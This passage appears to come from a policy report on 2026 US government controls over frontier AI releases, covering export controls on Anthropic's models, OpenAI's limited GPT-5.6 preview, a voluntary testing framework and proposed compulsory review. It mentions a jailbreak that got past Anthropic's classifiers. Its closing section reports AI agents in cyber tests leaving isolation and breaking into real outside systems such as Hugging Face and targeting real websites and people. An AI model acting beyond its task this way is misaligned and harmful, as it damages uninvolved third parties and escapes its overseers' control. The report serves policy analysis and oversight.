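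Anthropic published more evidence on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It reported that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities Fable had found. In one case, Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code that demonstrated an exploit. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models.

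Anthropic explained that it designed its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one. In its view, the Amazon technique got requests within this "safety margin" past the classifiers, but not the dangerous ones.

Outside specialists mostly agreed with the company. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions any defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

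All this is strong evidence that the output in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what other people could have done with the technique. If the researchers tried it only on easy flaws, a weaker model would match Fable, and the comparison wouldn't show how Fable would perform on a difficult target with the same bypass. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models, but it didn't describe any tests on harder software. Officials had some reason to want those tests, but it is more doubtful that they had reason to withdraw the model while waiting for them.

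The bypass is also a poor explanation for the controls on Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design, and Anthropic relied mainly on choosing its users carefully. A jailbreak of Fable was not evidence that Anthropic had chosen those users badly.

Officials had other worries that fit Mythos 5 better. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Semafor linked the controls to suspected Chinese access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a global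 telecommunications firm when the government asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. But an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company, Fortune (2026) reported.

Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports yet another reason. An official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. These reasons call for different remedies. A better classifier would deal with the bypass, but not with a suspect partner or a poorly defended government network. Anthropic therefore had no clear way of knowing what it had to do to get the controls lifted.

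### How the controls came off

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by that Sunday, but the first round of talks ended on Tuesday with the controls still in place. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter made no such exemption for Fable 5.

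The version with fewer safeguards therefore became available again first, to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. That order makes more sense if officials cared most about who was using the model than if they were mainly worried about the jailbreak.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. He attributed the decision to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also described two weeks of work with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Neither explanation would help another developer judge whether its own model was likely to face the same order.

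In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but interrupted harmless programming work more often. It also promised to give the government expanded early access to its most important models and their safeguards, have its staff work alongside government evaluators, and provide computing power for the evaluators' research. DW reported that Lutnick, in a letter seen by Reuters, tied the lifting of the controls to commitments from Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively.

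Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI did not publish this result. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's specialists thought highly of the safeguards that were in place when the Commerce Department acted. However, Anthropic gave no scores and didn't specify when CAISI had tested the old version. It also had reason to quote the most flattering part of CAISI's opinion.

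### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing officials its next model since before Anthropic's models were withdrawn. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science and technology office asked OpenAI to limit the launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

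OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick on June 24. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, and that officials had stepped in because it had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own figures gave this some support. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, thought Sol was slightly behind the newer Mythos 5.

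The preview began on June 26 with about 20 partners, a figure that Quartz takes from Bloomberg. OpenAI's accounts of how the partners were chosen differ. Publicly, the company wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. It told Roytburg and Nolan that it supplied names and officials gave feedback. But in a memo to employees, Altman wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

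If OpenAI drops any customer that officials dislike, their "feedback" amounts to approval. None of these accounts mentions a customer whom officials turned down, so it is hard to tell how binding the feedback was. The memo is probably the franker description, since Altman was explaining the delay to his own staff. It also suggests that officials were deciding about particular customers as well as about the model.

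OpenAI agreed to the arrangement but objected to it as a long-term default, because it kept good tools from ordinary users and defenders. The company presented the preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Altman told employees he hoped to release the models more widely a couple of weeks later.

CAISI carried out more tests during the preview. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reports that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer officials' questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI approval, and late that night the company announced that it would launch the model on July 9. General release came 13 days after the preview began, which was about the wait Altman had hoped for. OpenAI's customers may have had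 to wait longer for a new model, but they didn't lose one they were already using, as Anthropic's had.

### What changed between the two system cards

OpenAI published one system card with the preview and another with the general release in July. In the introduction to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company said it was starting with a small group at the government's request. The introduction to the July card understandably omits this explanation, since the preview was over.

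OpenAI's main conclusions stayed the same in both cards. It rated all three models High for cyber capability but not Critical, and gave the same reason.

The largest addition to the July introduction is about safeguards. OpenAI reported that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. It acknowledged that this would hinder some legitimate users and let them easily retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Because the comparison is with earlier models and not with the June preview, it doesn't show how much OpenAI tightened the safeguards in those 13 days.

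A change in OpenAI's statements suggests that it may have tightened its safeguards. In June, it expected feedback from the preview to help it reduce unnecessary blocks before the wider launch. In July, it stressed that it was starting conservatively and would reduce the inconvenience over time. CAISI's tests, the private testers or UK AISI's success in finding jailbreaks may have prompted this caution, but OpenAI didn't attribute the change to any of them.

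The July card contains no cyber result from CAISI, even though CAISI had been testing the model. OpenAI had at least summarised CAISI's findings on GPT-5.5, which it released in April without any such restriction. The public therefore learned less about the government's tests of the model it had asked OpenAI to limit than about its tests of GPT-5.5.

### Licences by another name

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described the result as an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules or public transparency. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab thought the government was turning existing legal powers into a backdoor licensing regime. Roytburg and Nolan report a related worry that, without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favour one company over another, and the other would have no legal remedy.

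There is some evidence for that worry in Anthropic's case. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using them. A White House official told Axios that the dispute had nothing to do with the events of June. But a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that settling the matter might depend on an "attitude fix" at the company, which a developer can't measure before a launch.

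When Axios reported that the government had approved the release of GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official pointed out that the June order rules out mandatory licensing and that all the testing and meetings were voluntary.

This is probably right about OpenAI's legal position, since no report mentions a legal order against the company and OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. It is plainly wrong about what happened to Anthropic in June, when the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement and threatened penalties.

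Lawyers seriously doubted that the department had the power to do that. The export rules cover goods, software and technology that leave the country or reach a foreign national, but Anthropic's users never receive the model. They only send it requests and get answers back. Mayer Brown notes that BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the bureau lacked it.

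The best argument for the department is that access does leak technology, because a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that skilled engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner inside the country as a deemed export. The department also relied on a clause about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but its order covered foreign nationals from everywhere. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

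No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Spencer Fane's lawyers had represented Legion. The administration could therefore send another such letter, and the developer that received it would face the same choice between complying at once and risking penalties while it went to court.

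That possibility gave the request to OpenAI its force. OpenAI could legally have refused, but its main rival had just lost two products in one evening. In June, an administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they didn't follow the voluntary route. These statements are hard to reconcile with the claim that release decisions rest entirely with the companies.

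OpenAI also had reasons other than fear to cooperate. It was already showing its model to officials before June 12, and a short preview gave it time to test its safeguards. The government also had a reasonable case for asking. Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and a model of similar strength was about to go on general sale weeks before the testing procedure was due. A 13-day delay for a further check was a fairly small burden.

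The tests themselves are the least documented part of the public record. On June 18, four members of the House asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind his order. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked who had prepared the evaluations and whether the department had held other companies' models to the same standard. Kessler gave brief answers a month later. He insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require such a review.

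A White House official said that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof", according to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a second-hand account. Even if both agencies were involved, they had little time. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday, and the 90-minute warning came at 1 p.m. on Friday. That was enough time to repeat one jailbreak and confirm that it worked, but probably not to run the same tasks on several other models and find out whether Fable gave an attacker anything extra, which Anthropic disputed. On the public evidence, the government had good reason to worry about what the underlying model could do, but not to treat this bypass as an emergency.

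The government did things in a better order with GPT-5.6. CAISI tested the model while few people could use it, and OpenAI's engineers were available to answer questions. But neither CAISI nor OpenAI has published what the tests found or what result would have justified a longer delay, so outsiders can't tell whether the findings influenced the July 9 release date.

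## The American voluntary framework and the proposals for compulsory review

The agencies finished their testing procedure around August 1, too late for the June releases. Because they have never published it, Executive Order 14409 is still the best public guide to how the process is supposed to work, and critics have mostly had to argue about the order's wording instead of the procedure.

### Section 3 of the order

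Section 3 of the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the testing process. It required them to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of NIST. The order doesn't mention CAISI, although by then CAISI had agreements to test models from five American developers.

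Clause (a) calls for a classified benchmarking process to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. NIST is not among those consulted. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), stresses that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body, makes the final decision. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how its model scored.

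Under the order, a developer can't decline the label. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, warned that the NSA decides which models get it "through a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest", and that only handing over access is voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes him and reads the order the same way. Koopman is right about the wording, but the NSA can hardly benchmark an unreleased model it doesn't have, so a developer that withholds access can probably avoid the label before launch. The NSA could still test the model once it was on sale. The label creates no duties under the order.

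Under the voluntary framework in clause (b), developers can ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered. If it does, they can give the government early access, under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. They can also work with officials to choose the trusted partners that will get the model first. The stated aim of this early access is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A bank or power company that gets the model early can look for its own weaknesses before attackers have a comparable model. It also gets a commercial advantage over competitors that have to wait, so the choice of partners matters even to companies with no interest in security policy.

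The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", and the public launch comes later. Many reports mistakenly counted the 30 days back from public release, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) and an AFP report published in The Standard as *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*.

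GPT-5.6 Sol came too early for the framework, but its dates show why it matters which release the 30 days are counted back from. OpenAI gave Sol to partners on June 26 and to the public on July 9. If the 30 days were counted back from the partner release, the government could have had the model from May 27. If they were counted back from the public launch, the government's access would have started on June 9, and about 20 outside organisations would have been using the model for the last 13 days of the review.

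Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government access for two days would still satisfy the clause. The order has no rule for a developer that skips the partner stage and goes straight to a public launch.

Under clause (c), Section 3 does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. A White House official relied on this in July when denying that OpenAI had needed permission to release GPT-5.6. But the clause limits only Section 3, not agencies' powers under other laws. The licence requirement that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's models in June therefore did not contradict the order, whatever other legal problems the requirement had.

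Section 5 adds that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials leaked a developer's secrets or took far longer than 30 days, the developer could sue only under a contract or another law.

Section 3 has no rule for what happens when government testers find something alarming. The testers can't formally delay the release, and the developer doesn't have to fix the problem or explain why it went ahead. The order leaves the people involved at the time to negotiate a response.

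### The framework completed in August

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that the missing details included the testing metrics and the starting date. On August 4 officials discussed the framework with leading companies, reportedly including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Most of what the public knows about its contents comes from people who spoke to reporters around that meeting.

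*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, gives the most detailed account of the framework's scope. Ramkumar's sources said the framework applied only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, as measured by benchmarks. Developers keep closed models on their own servers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are exempt. The sources expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but said SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part. They thought companies and officials could disagree about what counted as state of the art.

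If the framework really uses the phrase "state of the art", its standard is vague and, more seriously, rises as the best models improve. A model as capable as Mythos Preview was well above the rest in April but would have been some way behind the leaders by the end of the year, even though an attacker could do just as much with it. The order calls for a threshold, which could be a fixed level of capability. The classified benchmark may set such a level, and Ramkumar's sources may have described it loosely.

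The exemption for open models is probably meant to help American companies compete with Chinese ones, as AFP suggested. There is also a reasonable security case for it as long as the strongest closed models stay ahead of open ones, because testing those closed models gives the government its earliest warning of what attackers will soon have. But UK AISI found that the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 was only about four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. An American open model that got equally close would be released without review. Review before release would be more useful for that model than for a closed one, because its developer couldn't withdraw copies that people had already downloaded.

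*Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), an opinion article in The Blaze, relays further details from Axios. The government keeps its copy of each model in a secure environment, several officials are cleared to use it, and the developer's employees have only limited use of the model during the 30-day review. That last restriction would hinder developers, who use their newest models in their own research and need them to fix whatever the testers find. The order doesn't require this restriction, and a second-hand account in an opinion piece is weak evidence for such an unusual term. The writer may have misunderstood a narrower rule about who can use the government's copy.

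### The lawsuit over the text

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. On September 1 it sued the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Commerce Department and the Treasury (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It asked the court to make the agencies finish their search by September 15 and hand over, by September 30, everything they couldn't lawfully withhold (Protect Democracy, 2026).

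At that point the government seemed to accept that the framework was not classified. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reports that only parts of the process were classified, chiefly the benchmark. A spokesperson still defended the secrecy, arguing that the government doesn't have to release something to everyone just because it is unclassified.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request, but on October 30 the government refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described this as a refusal to produce key documents despite the agreement. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter and its Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives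 the agencies' reasons for withholding it. The agencies had found 30 records totalling 60 pages.

| Records | Length | Dates (2026) | Main reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | July 31 | National security; a cybersecurity information-sharing law; privileged advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 pages | May 24 | Privileged advice |
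| 27 emails and one Commerce Department letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model early | 46 pages | June 25 to September 17 | National security; the same law; confidential business information |

The government now claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and cites an exemption that protects only properly classified information. This is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's September statement that the framework itself was unclassified. Officials may have classified it since then, or the spokesperson may have been wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

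According to the index, the agencies drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office, then told the companies which partners they had cleared. This fits Sam Altman's memo about approval "customer by customer" better than it fits OpenAI's public account. It also supports Allen's complaint that the executive branch is choosing which customers get access, but not his further claim that officials choose which companies may release their products. The events of June give him some grounds for that claim.

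The first email is from June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 and five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore approving partners before they had finished the rules for doing so.

### GPT-6 Astra and later releases

No public record confirms that GPT-6 Astra went through the framework. OpenAI launched it in September, within the period the emails cover, but the government's letter names no company or model. Participants don't have to disclose a review, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

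Astra probably went through some version of the process. It was a closed American model from one of the companies most likely to be affected, and OpenAI had rated its cyber capability Critical. It is hard to imagine a sensible threshold that would have excluded it. If a review took place, outsiders don't know how long it lasted, whether the NSA or CAISI did most of the work, or whether it led OpenAI to change anything. The same is true of GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November.

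Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A complete ban seems unlikely, because UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and later a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The framework could still delay such sharing or require American approval for it, and either would make it harder for UK AISI to finish testing before a launch.

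### One agency as author and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order lets the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Experts outside the process would be unable to catch a mistake in the benchmark. Earlier tests give good reason to worry about this, since OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-Bench Pro was artificially lowering scores, and could discover this only because it had access to the grader.

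The federation proposes that the Defense Department choose outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already do classified work for the government. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. Adding an assessor takes time and money, but the federation thinks this is manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

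This would be a good way to find technical errors, but it would do less to guard against the influence of the NSA's own interests, which include acquiring these models and using them for intelligence work. The proposed centres are independent of AI companies but work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor that depends on the department might be slow to report that the NSA had set a threshold to suit itself. Also giving the results to a civilian agency or a congressional committee would reduce this risk, and wouldn't require publishing any of the tasks.

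The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. At present a hospital network that the government leaves out can't tell whether it failed a security check, applied too late or wasn't on a developer's customer list.

### Developers that decline, and reviews that are too short

The Congressional Research Service said a dangerous model could go undetected if major developers refused to take part, the criteria for covered models were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the problem. It also warned that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

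Refusal is the least likely of these for the largest companies. Executives told Ramkumar that bypassing the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns came up later. This pressure gets companies to cooperate without giving them rules. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complained that the United States still lacked a "statutory, predictable process". In his view, a voluntary framework for closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies. A smaller developer that officials aren't watching, or one that cares less about its relations with Washington, might well stay out.

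Thirty days is enough to run existing tests but can be too short to build new ones. Astra's median run on UK AISI's hardest range took less than two days, so testers could repeat such runs many times in a month. But UK AISI took five months to build that range, so if a model showed an unfamiliar ability in the first week of a review, the testers would have to improvise.

The developer also needs time to fix the flaws the testers find, and the testers need time to check the fixes. If the testers reported a flaw in the last week, a 30-day review could easily end with the final safeguards unchecked, as UK AISI's work on GPT-5.5 did.

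TecnoAndroid points out that narrow criteria would miss risky systems, while broad ones could overload agencies that have already lost staff to budget cuts. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order provided no new money, so the agencies have to fund the work from their existing budgets. They may only have enough money to apply fairly narrow criteria.

### Secrecy and the risk of helping attackers

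Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) criticises both the classified benchmark and the NSA director's final say. The government has a strong case for keeping the benchmark secret, because publishing tasks built on intelligence about real attacks could show an attacker which methods work and which systems the government worries about. Secrecy also helps to keep the tasks out of training data.

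The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the framework's procedural rules. An attacker gains very little from knowing how many days a review lasts, which checkpoint the developer must supply, who may see the results, or how a company can dispute a decision, but developers and their customers would find all of this useful. If every part of the seven-page document is too dangerous to release, the government would need to explain why.

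Whether to publish the names of trusted partners is a harder question. A list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would show foreign intelligence services where to try to steal it, and companies have ordinary commercial reasons to keep their customers confidential. Publishing criteria of the kind the Federation of American Scientists proposes would let people judge the system without naming the partners.

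Secrecy also makes it harder to learn from failures. If a model the government had reviewed were later involved in a serious attack, the public wouldn't know whether the testers had missed the problem, reported it and been ignored, or never seen that version.

### CAISI's capacity and independence

CAISI is the obvious agency to make more of this public, but with $10 million a year and no permanent director, it is poorly placed to do so. The Associated Press reports that one director lasted only days in April, his replacement resigned, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

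CAISI has published little about particular American models. In May the Commerce Department also took down its web page about the new testing agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link later led to CAISI's general website, and neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why.

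In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The story's sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that the administration could alter or tone down findings to please the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

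CAISI was never fully independent, since it belongs to a department run by a member of the president's cabinet. But the White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and it clears trusted partners. If it supervises the testers as well, outsiders will find it very hard to tell whether a test result led to a decision or a decision shaped the account of the test. Regular publication would be the simplest protection. The Associated Press contrasts CAISI with the American road-safety agency, which crash-tests cars and shares the data with the public.

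OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The company has a practical reason to want this, because a well-staffed centre with settled procedures would be less likely to delay a launch without warning.

### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and six companies signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which people sometimes confuse with the August framework. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of commitments to internal controls, a team that checks them, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Each company hires its own auditor under the accord, whereas government testers examine a model before its release under the August framework. Nvidia and Meta signed the accord, although the August framework exempts open models of the kind they develop.

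The accord had no firm timetable until officials met the companies on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same January date. The administration has not explained how it will check whether the companies meet these commitments.

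### The American AI Security Act

On November 10, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make review compulsory. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, working with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first releasing them and again before deploying substantially modified versions. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the reviews would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks.

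The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could get another 30. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, so the NSA would in effect have the licensing power that Trump's order disclaims. But if the government didn't finish the review in time, the developer could deploy the model.

That exception protects developers from an agency that blocks a model by never finishing its review, which is a real danger when the reviewer is also a potential customer and can work in secret. But it also means a dangerous model could go on sale because the testers were busy. If several large developers submitted models in the same month, the NSA would have to choose which to examine properly, and the others could go on sale by default. A better rule might let the government ask a court for more time when its testers have already found something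 serious.

The provision on modified models could cause even more trouble. OpenAI assessed an updated version of GPT-5.6 Sol 28 days after the original went on general release. If that update had counted as a substantial modification, a full first review would have taken longer than the gap between the two versions. Developers might make fewer updates, including ones that improve safeguards, or describe large changes as small ones. The regulations would need to define a substantial modification clearly, perhaps by how much the model's scores have changed.

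Gottheimer argues that private testing firms can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review. This is a good argument for involving the NSA, but it doesn't follow that the agency should have the final say. The bill separates the roles somewhat better than the order does, because Commerce would write the regulations and the NSA would conduct the reviews.

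In May the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested that CAISI lead on compulsory requirements, with a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes publishing hazard levels, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and stationing independent examiners inside the companies.

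| Arrangement | Who is covered | Who reviews | Effect on a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Models above a classified cyber threshold, if the developer volunteers | Federal agencies; the NSA director designates | None formally |
| American AI Security Act | Covered foundation models | NSA, under Commerce Department regulations | Generally depends on carrying out NSA recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline |
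| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Companies spending at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models, or earning at least $500 million from AI | Government reviewers, with CAISI leading on the requirements | Companies that fail lose eligibility for government contracts |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | AI models, by hazard level | Independent examiners inside companies | Safeguards must match the hazard level |

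The spending and revenue limits in the Americans for Responsible Innovation plan have a clear advantage over a classified threshold because a company can tell whether they apply to it. But the limits measure a company's size, and a small company could build a model that is very good at hacking. Relying on government contracts would also do little to restrain a developer that sells mostly to the public.

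The European Commission already has some of the legal power that these proposals would create. Under the European Union's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model to check that the developer is complying with the law or to investigate serious risks. It can demand access, appoint independent experts and fine a developer that refuses. However, developers don't need the Commission's approval before each release, so this power is mostly useful for investigating models already on the market. A legal right to test models is also of limited use without skilled testers who regularly publish their findings. Britain has no equivalent law, so UK AISI depends on developers' consent, but it has published far more about the hacking ability of frontier models than CAISI or the NSA has.

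The American AI Security Act went to two House committees in November and will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Gottheimer's party will then control both chambers, so a new version would have better prospects, though the president could still veto it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand the reporting of safety incidents and leave stricter state laws in place. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, is due to report on the technology's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February.

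## Keeping a cyber test from harming real systems

If Congress made pre-release review mandatory, government staff would test more powerful models with their safeguards off. In 2026, several tests of that kind reached people and companies that were not involved. Developers ran some, private contractors ran others, and the British government ran one.

The choices that make a test realistic also create the danger. Besides reducing the safeguards, a tester may open an internet connection, because attackers use the internet to download tools and look things up. With safeguards on, a classifier will probably catch a model that strays outside its task. With them off, the main protection left is the boundary of the test network. If the tester has opened that too, the safety of other people's systems depends on the model staying within its task.

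### Failed isolation at OpenAI, Anthropic and Irregular

In July, OpenAI's agents left an isolated environment during an internal cyber test and broke into Hugging Face. They were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI had expected the isolation to hold, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Hugging Face recovered a record of roughly 17,600 actions by the agents, which touched four accounts on four outside services.

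Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts from the company's past tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search found three cases in which a model had broken into an outside organisation's systems, and Anthropic disclosed them on July 30. The search had missed a batch of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case among them, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

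All four cases happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given Claude access to the open internet. According to SC Media, two of the organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything until the company told them. A lack of complaints is therefore not good evidence that a tester's past tests harmed nobody.

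In the OpenAI test affected by Irregular's configuration mistake, a made-up target had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real one. Irregular later said that its customers' public disclosures all came from one issue in one test scenario. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* lists a similar incident with Meta's Muse Spark, and Meta had also hired Irregular. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* adds Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI to the companies that have disclosed unwanted behaviour by agents. Counting companies probably exaggerates the number of separate failures, because one contractor's mistake can lead to several disclosures.

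### UK AISI's incident

In late July, UK AISI gave agents internet access while comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and that it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Both were standard in its cyber testing. No agent broke out of its sandbox, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also points out, but the agents could already reach the internet from inside it.

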